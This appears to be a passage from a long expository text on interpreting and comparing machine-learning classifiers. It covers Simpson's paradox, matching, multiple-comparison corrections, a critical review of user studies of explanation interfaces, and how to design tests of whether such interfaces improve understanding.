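Boxer leaves the analyst to guess which features separate the disagreements. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-From-Disagreement*, train another classifier to find them:

1. Score the same cases with both models, A and B.
2. Take the highest-scoring share for each model, such as the top 15%. These are the cases the model "captures".
3. Keep the cases that only one of the models captured.
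4. Separate the correct captures from the false alarms.
5. For each of these two sets, train a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell A's cases from B's. Its inputs are "meta-features" that the analyst finds meaningful, whether or not A or B used them.
6. Explain the discriminator with SHAP.

Using the same share for both models in step 2 makes the comparison fair. In one example that used the top 15%, the cutoff was 0.2516 for one model and 0.2682 for the other.

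In their main example, Wang and colleagues at Visa compared two models for checking whether merchants who register as restaurants really are restaurants. One was tree-based, and the other was a recurrent neural network, which reads each merchant's transactions as a sequence. On about 3.8 million merchants, the tree model had the better AUC, but the network had the better log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, so the metrics didn't settle which model to use. The discriminator showed that the network correctly captured more of the merchants with approved transactions on many days, while the tree model captured more of the less active ones. The experts had expected a sequence model to benefit from longer histories.

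The false alarms in step 4 matter because a model can capture more cases simply by giving higher scores. In a second application, predicting clicks on advertisements, a recurrent network correctly captured more clicks than a tree model on sites with high click rates, but it also produced more false alarms there. It may just have predicted clicks more often on those sites, without recognizing them any better. When Wang and colleagues compared two networks on the merchants, one captured more real restaurants among the less active merchants and also raised fewer false alarms there, which is a real advantage.

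The usual ranking by mean absolute contribution worked poorly for this purpose. It put one meta-feature first even though that feature's values looked similar in cases favoring either network. Wang and colleagues added a "contrast" measure, which compares a meta-feature's values when it pushes towards A with its values when it pushes towards B. They then used the top 15 meta-features from different rankings to combine two click models. On data from a later day, which played no part in choosing the features, the combination did slightly better than the better single model. Its AUC was 0.7469 with the contrast ranking and 0.7455 with the usual one, against 0.7397 for the single model.

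The SHAP values describe the discriminator, not the two models. If the discriminator can hardly tell A's cases from B's, its most important feature explains very little, so the discriminator's accuracy on new cases should appear above the chart. Eight experts took part in the case studies and gave favorable feedback, but four were co-authors.

### When the whole and the parts disagree

A comparison can point in one direction for a whole dataset and in the other direction for every group within it. This is Simpson's paradox. Here are the lender's errors for 1,000 online and 1,000 branch applicants:

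| | Online | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 10 of 200 (5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| Self-employed | 240 of 800 (30%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| All | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 134 of 1,000 (13.4%) |

The classifier's overall error rate is almost twice as high for online applicants as for branch applicants, even though it is lower online among both salaried applicants (5% versus 8%) and self-employed applicants (30% versus 35%). The overall comparison reverses because self-employed applicants are harder to classify and 80% of them applied online. If half the applicants in each channel were self-employed, the error rates would be (5% + 30%) / 2 = 17.5% online and (8% + 35%) / 2 = 21.5% in branches.

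A manager who needs to know what share of online applicants will get a wrong decision should use the 25%, while a developer who wants to know whether something about online applications makes the classifier less accurate should use the adjusted rates.

Splitting the data further isn't always right, however. Suppose the online form makes it easy to skip questions, and the classifier does badly on incomplete applications. Comparing complete and incomplete applications only with others of the same kind would hide the harm the form does. Whether to adjust for a feature depends on what causes what, which the table can't show.

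Teng, Ahn and Lin (2023) built *VISPUR*, an interface for finding and explaining such reversals. In their example, participants in a US job-training program earned less than non-participants overall, but more when Black and non-Black people were compared separately. Black people were more likely to take part and also earned less, probably because they faced greater disadvantages. Someone who saw only the overall figures might have shut down the program.

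VISPUR starts by ranking possible confounders, meaning features that influence both sides of the comparison. For a yes-or-no outcome, it measures how much the odds ratio changes when a logistic regression includes the feature:

confounding score = |adjusted odds ratio − original odds ratio| / original odds ratio

For the lender, the odds ratio for an error is 2.15 when comparing online with branch applicants, and about 0.75 after adjusting for employment. The score is therefore about 0.65. A second measure shows how unevenly a feature is spread between the two groups:

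imbalance = (mean in group 1 − mean in group 2) / √( (variance 1 + variance 2) / 2 )

The self-employed make up 80% of one group and 20% of the other, so the imbalance is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. VISPUR warns the analyst when the average imbalance exceeds 0.2.

Checking both the confounding score and the imbalance helps, because odds ratios can change even without confounding. Suppose two groups are the same size and a feature is equally common in both. In the first group, the outcome occurs in 80% of cases with the feature and 50% of those without it. In the second, the rates are 50% and 20%. The odds ratio is 4 in each group but only 3.4 overall. The confounding score is therefore 0.16, although the imbalance is zero and there is no confounding to correct.

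After choosing the features to split by, the analyst sees each subgroup as two circles joined by a colored line. Each circle's height shows the average outcome, and its size shows the number of people. A gray pair shows the whole dataset. In a Simpson's paradox, the gray line slopes in the opposite direction from the colored lines, and the differences in circle size show why.

Teng and colleagues tested VISPUR with 21 people who knew basic statistics. Each person used VISPUR for one scenario and a table with bar charts for another, in random order. Each scenario used simulated data with 1,500 records and six features. On 15 questions about confounders, subgroups and what to decide, average accuracy was 85% with VISPUR and 70% with the table. Participants were also more certain of their answers with VISPUR (72%) than with the table (53%).

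That is a clear improvement, but participants had about 35 minutes of instruction and practice, mostly on VISPUR. It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the charts and how much from the software's ranking of confounders. Accuracy was lowest for the final decision. One participant kept recommending a training program because it "shouldn't be bad", regardless of what the charts showed.

VISPUR also shows a "Simpson's Paradox" warning when a subgroup's association contradicts the overall one. In small subgroups, this often happens by chance. If the true effect in each of ten subgroups is only as large as its standard error, there is an 82% chance that at least one estimate will have the wrong sign. The warning would be more useful if it appeared only when the subgroup's interval excluded zero.

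### Matching cases before comparing them

Instead of adjusting the rates, the lender could compare matched pairs, each with one online and one branch applicant of the same employment type. There are enough applicants for 200 salaried and 200 self-employed pairs. At the rates in the table, the classifier would be wrong for 70 of the 400 online applicants (17.5%) and 86 of the 400 branch applicants (21.5%), which are the same rates that adjustment gives. Matching is easier to explain to people who don't work with statistics, and an analyst can open any pair and read both cases. But it leaves out 600 online and 600 branch applicants, and the interface should show those numbers.

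*Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis* (Huang, Lu and Ma, 2026) describes an interface for a model that estimates each cancer patient's risk of dying, using records of which staff read or wrote the patient's notes. Doctors who saw the interface asked for matching. The first demonstration compared two colorectal cancer patients. Each had 230 different staff on record, but the model estimated their average risks at 86.5% and 46.0%. In week 9, the lower-risk patient had 36 active staff of 11 types, while the other had 22 of two types.

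A clinician asked whether the two patients had the same cancer stage and had waited equally long for their first treatment. If not, the disease could explain the difference in risk. The suggested matching variables were age, gender, stage, treatment pathway, time to first treatment and type of first therapy. Experts also asked to see the patients' other illnesses.

For the second demonstration, Huang and colleagues chose two patients from another site, both with stage 2B colorectal cancer. They had similar numbers of staff (272 and 269) and notes (about 22,000 and 21,000). The first patient, who died, had an average estimated risk of 96.6%, while the second, who survived, had an average of 6.1%. In one week, the survivor had eight active staff with nine links between them, where a link means that two people used the same note. The patient who died had four active staff and one link.

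This is a better comparison, but two patients at the same stage can still differ in age, treatment and general health. Huang and colleagues also picked the pair because their outcomes differed, and picked the week because the survivor's risk changed sharply. They present the contrast as a hypothesis and call for larger matched groups. The experts pointed out that more contact between staff can also be a sign of complications.

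Matching on everything the clinician listed would be difficult, because six variables with three levels each have 729 combinations and the first site had only 143 colorectal patients. A common solution is to match on the propensity score, the estimated chance that a case belongs to one group rather than the other, given its other features. VISPUR's automatic mode uses a related method, a decision tree that looks for subgroups in which both sides are similar. Neither method can balance features that weren't recorded. For those that were, the interface should show the imbalance in each one after matching, since a good match on the propensity score doesn't guarantee a good match on every feature.

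### How many differences chance produces

Someone who looks through enough pairs of patients and enough weeks will find a striking contrast, and the same is true of cohorts. Comparing each of eight cohorts with the rest of the data on 40 features makes 320 comparisons. If no real differences exist and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about 16 will still be significant. An analyst who never runs a test has the same problem, because looking at a chart and deciding that nothing stands out is also a comparison.

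Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people exploring data visually report patterns that aren't real. The participants explored synthetic data, so the researchers knew which patterns were real. More than 60% of the insights they reported were false. The figure would be different for data with more or stronger real patterns, but it shows that a convincing appearance is poor evidence that a pattern is real.

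The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 320 tests, a difference needs a p-value below 0.00016. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it misses many real differences.

False-discovery control is less strict. It accepts that some findings will be false and limits their expected share. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for a limit of 10% works like this:

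1. Sort all 320 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest with 0.10 × *k* / 320. The limit is 0.0003 for the first, 0.003 for the tenth and 0.006 for the twentieth.
3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is within its limit, and accept that difference and all those with smaller p-values.

A third approach is to explore one half of the data and test only the interesting differences on the other half. Suppose 20 of the 320 differences are real, and each would have an 80% chance of reaching the 5% level in the full data. On average, the approaches would find roughly this:

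| Approach | Real differences found, out of 20 | False differences found |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 15 |
| False-discovery control at 10% | 9 | 1 |
| False-discovery control at 5% | 6 | 0.3 |
| Explore one half, confirm on the other | 5 | 0.4 |
| Bonferroni | 3 | 0.05 |

Without correction, almost half of the findings are false. Controlling the false-discovery rate at 10% removes nearly all the false findings but also loses 7 of the 16 real ones. In the table, a difference counts for the split only if it reaches the 5% level in both halves and has the same direction. The split's results are close to those of false-discovery control at 5%. Zgraggen and colleagues similarly found that accounting for every comparison did about as well as using a separate validation dataset.

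The better method for an exploring analyst depends on how they work. False-discovery control uses all the data, but it needs a complete list of comparisons, including those the analyst dismissed, because correcting only the most interesting p-values would let through too many false findings. The interface would have to log every chart the analyst opens, and even then the log wouldn't show which bars they compared. A finding can also lose significance as the analyst makes more comparisons. A p-value of 0.001 meets the 5% limit if it is the smallest of 50, but not if it is the smallest of 100. Analysts may well ignore a correction that penalizes them for exploring further.

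With held-out data, the analyst can try anything in the first half. But every cohort is half as large, so a group of 40 patients becomes two groups of about 20, with much wider intervals. The second half also provides a valid test only once. If an analyst checks a finding there, adjusts the cohort's rule and checks again, the second half has become part of the exploration. An interface could prevent this by hiding the held-out results until the analyst has written down the cohort, the feature and the expected direction, and by recording each attempt.

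The split must also keep related cases together. If a third of a dataset consists of copies of one post, as in the Reddit sample that a Texture user explored, a random split puts copies in both halves, so any pattern in that post will appear in both. The same happens when one patient's visits are divided between the halves. Even a careful split can't expose a fault that is present in both halves, such as the hospital's missing medication records. Only data from another hospital or a later period could have shown that the pattern was specific to that hospital or period.

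Most analysts could reasonably explore freely, label every finding as provisional, and confirm the few differences that would change a decision. In very large datasets, even differences too small to matter can be statistically significant. For example, error rates of 10.0% and 10.3% in two cohorts of 100,000 cases each differ significantly (p = 0.03), but few people would retrain a classifier over 0.3 percentage points. Analysts should therefore consider the size of a difference, with its confidence interval, before its p-value.

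## What happened when people used complete interfaces

An analyst can read every chart in an interface correctly and still misunderstand the classifier. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to watch people use the whole interface and decide how to measure success. They have measured finished tasks, correct answers, satisfaction and confidence, which don't always improve together. One user of a tool called Explain-ML made a classifier less accurate but became more confident in it.

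### One explanation at a time, or all together

DashAI is open-source software for training models without writing code. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, used it to test whether people are more satisfied when they view explanations in stages. Ten novices and ten people with machine-learning experience trained a classifier on customer data and watched a video on how to read three kinds of explanation. The first was permutation importance, which ranks features by how much the classifier's performance drops when the software shuffles their values. The other two were a partial dependence plot and a KernelSHAP explanation of one case. Five novices and five experienced participants produced and analyzed one explanation at a time. The other ten participants produced all three and analyzed them together.

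Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the ten people who viewed the explanations in stages and the ten who viewed them together (U = 38, p = 0.38). U compares each person in one group with each person in the other, which makes 100 pairs. One group was more satisfied in 38 pairs and the other in 62, with each tie counted as half for each group. A result significant at the 5% level would have needed a split of 23 to 77 or wider. With so few people, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if one group would truly be more satisfied in about five pairs in six, so it can't distinguish a moderate effect of staging from none.

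At least 80% of participants succeeded at each explanation task. But success meant that the explanation appeared on the screen and the participant interpreted it aloud, so a wrong interpretation could count as a success. According to the paper's appendix, only the first half of the participants received the separate explanations, and only the second half received the joint analysis. If that is right, these success rates come from ten people each, not the 20 stated with the results, and a difference of ten percentage points represents one person.

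The median participant strongly agreed that the explanations "show me how accurate it is", where "it" is the trained model. Partial dependence plots and SHAP charts don't show accuracy, and permutation importance shows only how far performance would fall if a feature were shuffled. Many participants may therefore have read more into the charts than was there. Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations improved people's confidence and their sense of being able to predict the system. However, all participants saw explanations and answered these questions only afterwards, so the study had no baseline for measuring improvement.

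The study varied only the timing of each explanation. It didn't test links between levels, such as clicking on a feature to see the cases behind it.

*What is Interpretable?* (2018) reports a test in which 14 doctors saw different sequences of evidence about a neural network and rated their confidence in the system. More evidence didn't always raise their confidence. Thirty computer scientists tried to predict the average doctor's ratings, but their predictions differed from what the doctors reported. This mismatch is a good reason to test a new panel with its intended users before adding it. The ratings can't show which sequence was most informative, though, because a doctor who becomes less confident may have understood the model better.

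### Filtering, details on demand and edits

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, compared interactive explanations with a static baseline. Their 24 participants had varying knowledge of machine learning and birds, and looked at explanations of how a model identified birds in photos. Some explanations were heatmaps, some were bar charts of concepts such as "wings", and some pointed to similar regions in training photos. Each came in four versions:

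- **Static:** the explanation alone.
- **Filtering:** a slider hides or shows parts according to their importance.
- **Overlays:** hovering over part of the explanation reveals the name or position of a part of the bird, a form of details on demand.
- **Counterfactuals:** six menus change parts of the bird, for example from a red wing to a blue one, and the explanation and prediction update where the change affects them.

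Every participant tried all 12 combinations, with about two minutes for each. They preferred overlays to both the static version and counterfactuals, and found overlays best for connecting regions of the photo to parts of the bird, but their ratings of how well they understood the model didn't differ significantly between versions. They also had to name the most and least important parts of each bird, but the published comparison is based on their ratings and comments, not on how many answers were right.

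Counterfactuals overwhelmed 12 of the 24 participants. Six menus with two options each allow 64 versions of a photo, and one change could alter several parts of the explanation at once. In 61 of 72 trials, participants dealt with this by changing one part of the photo and restoring it before changing another. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that an interface could allow only one edit at a time.

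But the interactive version, though overwhelming, also corrected some misreadings. Sixteen participants were confused by the static concept charts, and six people reached a more accurate reading by editing the bird and watching what changed. One of them worked out what a crossed-out concept meant this way. Keeping only the most popular version would have removed this benefit. A sensible compromise would be to open with a clear static view and put the edits behind a button.

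The explanations were mock-ups, and some versions differed in more than their interactivity. For example, the heatmap filter replaced the color gradient with a plain mask. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might keep editing until an explanation matches what they already believed. Two minutes was probably too short to show whether this happens.

### Four tools tested on their own

RuleMatrix, an interface from 2018, was tested with questions that had right answers. It approximates a classifier with an ordered list of if-then rules. Each rule has a row and each feature a column, and small charts at the side show how many cases a rule covers and how often the classifier is wrong about them. After a 15-minute tutorial and a few minutes to explore, nine people answered questions about a neural network that predicts diabetes, such as which rule covers the most patients and what the network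 would predict for a given patient. They got 120 of 126 answers right and took just under 15 minutes on average. Two of the six errors came from confusing "29 < x" with "x < 29" in the written answer options, rather than from misreading the matrix.

This is decent evidence that people can read the matrix after a short lesson, but weaker evidence that they understood the network, because the rules only approximate it. In the developers' example, a list of 22 rules agreed with a diabetes network on 91% of cases, so someone who followed the rules perfectly would mispredict the network's output for about one patient in eleven. Nobody tested whether a plain text list of the same rules would have worked as well.

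The interface in *InterVLS* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) explains an image classifier through a simple linear model that imitates it using 584 concepts, such as "wheel" or "television stand". The user marks concepts that should count for more or less, and the software retrains the linear model. Ten computer science students had to raise the linear model's score above the original classifier's, first for bicycles and then for TV monitors. All ten succeeded, taking an average of seven minutes for the first task and four for the second.

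Eight of the ten participants began with the overview of classes and chose its largest shaded areas, which mark the biggest gaps between the imitation and the original. This supports starting with an overview, but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from 49% to 94%. The task also encouraged this choice, because participants had to close a gap and the overview shaded the gaps. Users with a particular image in mind might have started elsewhere.

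The interface showed the new score after every round, so participants could reach the goal partly by trial and error, with less understanding than the task seems to require. The tuning also improved only an imitation of the classifier and left the original unchanged. Before replacing the original with the imitation, someone would have to test the imitation on images not used in the tuning.

*A Human-Centered Multiperspective and Interactive Visual Tool For Explainable Machine Learning* (Lopes, Soares and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2019 test of Explain-ML. Five PhD students and a postdoctoral researcher, all computer scientists, used the tool to examine a random forest that sorts university web pages into classes such as "student" and "course". The research team guided them through the accuracy figures, the class sizes, the most and least important words, single pages and the confusion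 matrix, then asked them for improvements to the classifier. All six said they would use the tool.

The participants were enthusiastic, but their improvements to the classifier were less impressive. Three participants removed words that the classifier hardly used. For one of them, this raised the score that counts every page equally but lowered the one that counts every class equally. These scores can easily diverge because the dataset has 3,764 pages in the class "other" and only 137 in "staff". Another participant removed words that looked like noise and changed some settings. When the results fell, the participant said, "Wow, I made the whole thing worse". The same person still reported more confidence in the classifier, because the words it now relied on made more sense and were easier to explain to others.

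That reaction may be reasonable, because good test scores can hide a bad shortcut, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting". A classifier with slightly lower scores and more sensible words could do better on new data. But this participant had no new data to test it on, and was more confident because the words looked plausible.

ConceptExplainer, from 2022, comes closest to covering the full path from overview to single cases. It explains an image classifier with 1,000 classes through concepts, which are groups of similar image patches, such as stripes. Ten people without deep-learning expertise used it for an average of 86 minutes. They explained aloud which concepts made sense for a class, what two similar classes had in common, and what the classifier had learned about vehicles. They rated the interface positively, but the developers didn't score their conclusions.

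At least two participants noticed, without prompting, that some images labeled "tiger cat" showed tigers. Anyone can check that finding by looking at the images, so it is better evidence than a rating. Participants also had problems that the ratings alone would not have shown. Some concepts had no recognizable pattern, and four people had trouble matching concepts to parts of an image. One participant asked why the concepts counted against "cab" in every taxi image even though the classifier had labeled those images correctly, and the interface did not explain this. An explanation of the baseline or of the other classes' scores might have helped.

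### When people trust charts they misread

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted faults in 1994 census data and tested whether eleven data scientists at a large technology company would find them. Each participant received the data, a model that classified incomes as high or low, and a tutorial. Five used SHAP's charts, and six used charts from InterpretML, which fits a generalized additive model. Both sets of charts covered overall feature importance, single features and single cases.

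| Problem | How it appeared | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly filled-in values | 10% of the high earners had their age set to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education appeared in two forms | 3 of 11 |
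| Arbitrary bins | Weekly working hours fell into four uneven groups | 3 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | A question asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. The questions almost directly raised the two problems that most people found. To find the others, participants had to be more suspicious of the charts or the data. Meanwhile, they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

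The false ages should have been the easiest fault to see because they produced a spike at 38, much like the dip in Krause and colleagues' glucose curve. One participant saw the spike and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Others trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The false charts made people less confident that the classifier was reasonable. But they didn't significantly change how ready for use people thought it was, or how many voiced suspicions about it. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated it as ready.

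Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described what the score axis represented in the chart of a single case, and only 1.9% did so for the overview. About half showed no understanding of the axis in either chart, and many of these thought the scores were the true classes or the model's predictions. A one-line caption on each axis, such as "how far this feature moved the score from the average", would be a simple remedy worth testing.

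People's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy on four questions about reading the charts, leaving about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. People who read the charts more accurately, and those with more machine-learning experience, were less inclined to deploy the classifier.

People also read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's. But the two tools explained different classifiers, and Rich Caruana, one of the paper's authors, had already published work on additive models. I would want a test by another team before choosing a tool based on this result.

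### Replies and follow-ups

The 2020 study couldn't show whether people would have done better without charts, because everyone had them. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added that comparison in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. It is a follow-up rather than an independent replication, because it shares its first author with the 2020 study and uses a different design. One group worked in an ordinary programming notebook, two had static charts from SHAP or an additive model, and two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool.

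The questions resembled this one: which small change would flip a Titanic passenger's predicted outcome from survival to death? In the paper's example, raising the passenger's age from 37 to 70 is a plausible but wrong answer, because the passenger was traveling first class. People with static charts spent a fifth as much time as those without any, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Kaur and colleagues think the charts encouraged people to stop at the first answer that seemed good enough.

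Some analysts might accept that loss of accuracy to save time on a quick first look. But they may not know they are giving up accuracy, since more accurate answers tended to come with lower confidence and more skepticism.

Kaur and colleagues had expected interactivity to make people think more carefully, but participants with the interactive tools also gave inaccurate answers, reported more mental effort and rated the tools as less usable. This is the strongest evidence here against assuming that a richer interface helps. However, it covers only two general-purpose tools, and a drill-down built around a particular team's questions could do better.

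*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis carried out at the bank ING, followed the 2020 design with ten people. Unclear charts again led participants to rely on intuition. But the charts also made participants suspicious of the explanations, the data and the classifier, which is a healthier response than accepting the spike at 38, and some wanted to consult other stakeholders before trusting an explanation.

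It is unclear how much experience protects people from settling for plausible answers. More experienced people were more cautious in the 2020 survey, but prior experience didn't prevent the problem in the 2024 experiment. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that novices were driven by curiosity and experts by efficiency and caution. The desire for efficiency may explain why experts also take shortcuts.

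Making explanations easier to read may not be enough. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people were more likely to misinterpret highly comprehensible explanations, overconfidently reading into them information they didn't contain. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, report that across charts of biased models, trust was lower where comprehension was higher. Lower trust was the right response to these models, so choosing a chart for its high trust ratings would have been a mistake.

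### How much these studies can support

| Interface | Participants | Comparison | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DashAI (2026) | 20 | In stages or all together | Satisfaction | No significant difference |
| Bird explanations (2025) | 24 | Static and three interactive versions | Ratings and preferences | Overlays preferred, self-rated understanding no different |
| ConceptExplainer (2022) | 10 | None | Ratings and comments | Positive ratings, some labeling errors found |
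| RuleMatrix (2018) | 9 | None | Correct answers | 120 of 126 |
| InterVLS (2023) | 10 | None | Beating a target score | All succeeded |
| Explain-ML (2025) | 6 | None | Interviews | All would use it, mixed results when changing the model |
| SHAP and InterpretML, observed (2020) | 11 | Two tools | Planted problems found | 2.5 of 6 on average |
| SHAP and InterpretML, survey (2020) | 197 | Two tools, real or false charts | Reading accuracy, confidence, readiness for use | Few could describe the score axis |
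| Static and interactive tools (2024) | 119 | No explanation tool | Correct answers and time | Static charts faster but 17% less accurate |

Four of these nine studies had no comparison condition, and only the 2024 experiment included people who worked without explanations. Seven had 24 participants or fewer. In five, researchers tested an interface they had built, and in a sixth they tested their own mock-ups. The SUBPLEX interviews and the SAEfarer pilot fit the same pattern, but the Squares study is an exception because it included a controlled comparison.

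Developers who test their own tool also choose the tasks, and they naturally choose ones the tool can handle. Participants may also be polite about the tool, particularly if they are students in the same field. When all six people in a study say they would use a tool, the 95% interval for the share of similar people who would say the same extends down to 61%. That interval doesn't measure how many would actually use it.

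Small studies are still worth running because they are good at finding problems. If a fault affects 30% of users, a study with six participants has an 88% chance of including at least one affected user. If it affects 5%, the chance is only 26%. Lopes and colleagues justify using six participants on similar grounds, saying it gives in-depth insight into a system. Three of the six asked to see which words mattered for each class, and another wanted to compare word importance before and after a change. A survey of 200 people with fixed questions could easily have missed both requests.

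Studies with experts can also show designers what people use these tools for. *Gamut* describes an interface that its developers used as a probe to learn why professional data scientists interpret models. The participants had different reasons, tailored their explanations to different audiences, and often had to balance simplicity against completeness. A test of speed and accuracy on one fixed task would have revealed little of this. But researchers need a comparison with answers they can score to show that one interface works better than another.

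These studies all observed short-term use. The sessions with DashAI, InterVLS, ConceptExplainer and the bird explanations lasted from about 30 minutes to 100 minutes. Kaur and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that longer studies might reveal different behavior, Panigrahi and colleagues called for repeated sessions, and Huang and colleagues planned a longer study of InterVLS in industrial use. Over several weeks, people might learn what the axes mean and become more careful, or they might stop opening the detailed views once the novelty wore off.

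Developers could learn a lot by leaving the tool with the participants who said they would use it. A month later, the developers could check how many participants had opened it again without a reminder, how often those people had gone from an overview to the cases behind it, and which changes to the classifier had followed. The developers would still need to test each change on new data.

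## Testing whether people understand the classifier better

Suppose the lender's developers want to find out whether a new interface helps loan officers understand the classifier. They need a test that the interface could fail. It might go like this:

1. **Write down the claim.** For example, loan officers who explore the classifier with the interface for 30 minutes will then predict its decisions on new applicants better than officers who used a plain table, by at least 10 percentage points. Registering the claim and the analysis in advance stops the developers from picking whichever measure turns out best.
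2. **Choose a task with a known answer.** In forward simulation, participants predict what the classifier will output for new cases. In a planted-fault test, researchers build a fault into the classifier or its data and count who finds it.
3. **Choose a baseline that people would really use.** A sortable table with the same applicants, scores and decisions would do. Both groups need the same amount of time and equally good training.
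4. **Set the number of participants** from the smallest difference that would matter.
5. **Assign people to the groups at random, and take both tools away before the prediction test.** Otherwise participants may just read the answers off the screen.
6. **Record accuracy, time and confidence separately.** If officers are 80% sure of their answers on average but get only 60% right, they are overconfident by 20 points.
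7. **Decide what would count as failure.** If the 95% interval for the gain runs from −3 to +6 points, the claim is almost certainly wrong. If it runs from −3 to +14, the test hasn't settled the question.

The test cases should make it hard to score well without understanding the classifier. If the classifier accepts 80% of applicants, an officer who always answers "accepted" will be right 80% of the time, so half the test cases should be refusals. Officers can also score well by giving their own decision on each applicant, because a good classifier and a good officer mostly agree, so the test should include plenty of applicants whom the classifier gets wrong.

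### How many people the test needs

Suppose the officers' scores on the prediction task have a standard deviation (SD) of 20 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

For a difference of 10 points, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.01 = 62.7, so the developers need 63 people per group, or 126 in all. Other assumptions give these group sizes:

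| Smallest difference that matters | SD of 15 points | SD of 20 points | SD of 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 16 | 28 | 41 |
| 10 points | 36 | 63 | 91 |
| 5 points | 142 | 251 | 362 |

A study with two groups of 12, a typical size for studies of complete interfaces, would reliably detect only a difference of about 23 points or more. Asking more questions helps a little, because it reduces the effect of luck on each person's score. If officers get about 65% right on average, going from 20 questions to 40 would cut the number of people needed per group from 63 to about 55.

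Researchers usually guess the SD. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assumed an SD of 17.3 points and recruited about 50 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points with a one-sided test. But in two of the groups they compared, the SDs were 23.7 and 17.9 points. The group averages differed by 6.6 points, and the result was inconclusive. With that much variation, they would have needed about 125 people per group to reliably detect a difference that small. A small pilot gives a better estimate than a guess, although it can also be far off.

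### Predictions from partly wrong explanations

The groups in that study saw explanations of different quality. Each case was a curve of 200 points that went up and down at random. A simulated classifier put the curve in class A if one short stretch contained an added peak, and in class B if it contained an added valley. The random bumps elsewhere were about as large, so participants needed a heatmap to know where to look. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area fell on the right stretch. Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

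| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a heatmap that was 70% correct was almost useless. Baer and colleagues deliberately prevented people from using common sense, and errors in explanations may do less harm in tasks where people can use it. The researchers also gave every group a heatmap, so they couldn't measure how well people would have done without one.

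The average of 69.0% combines two groups of participants. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed close to 50%. Anyone running such a test should plot each person's score, because an interface that helps half its users a lot needs different improvements from one that helps everyone a little.

Of the 23 successful participants, 12 could name the rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. These last 11 may have found the rule hard to put into words, or they may have learned to use the heatmap without working out what the classifier did. Asking for both predictions and a description takes little effort, and a mismatch between the two is a good reason to interview the participant.

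### How people reason from contributions

People can also predict a classifier's output by doing arithmetic on the explanation. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a classifier's decisions from five features. Some saw signed contributions, drawn as bars pointing towards one class or the other. All of these students ended up adding the bars, mostly by looking at the longest ones.

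Other students saw importance bars, which had no direction. Some recalled earlier cases that had similar values for the features with the longest bars. Some guessed each bar's direction from experience and then added the bars up. A few ignored the feature values and looked for patterns in the bars, such as "if this bar is longer than that one, it's type 1". This is a poor strategy because a feature's importance depends on its value.

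The researchers then tested 335 people online. Each person practiced on ten cases per session, then predicted 18 with the bars and 18 without them. A comparison group never saw the bars. Each dataset had its own classifier and explanation method.

| What participants saw | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contributions | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| The same people without them | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
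| Unsigned importance | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| The same people without it | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| No bars at any stage | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

The forest data are the best argument for testing people after the explanation is removed. With signed contributions on the screen, people were right almost 95% of the time. Once the contributions were removed, they did no better than people who had never seen an explanation, so they had learned to add up bars but not how the classifier treated elevation or distance to water. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that practice with explanations generally helped people afterwards, which fits the income results but not the forest results.

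To estimate how common each strategy was, they wrote a small computer model of each one and checked which model best matched each person's answers. When the bars were unsigned, 22% to 35% of participants, depending on the dataset, answered as if they were ignoring them. Random guessing was the best match for 14.2% of all participants. Each match was based on only 18 answers, but the results suggest that it is worth showing the sign of each contribution, and that a tutorial should teach people how to combine contributions.

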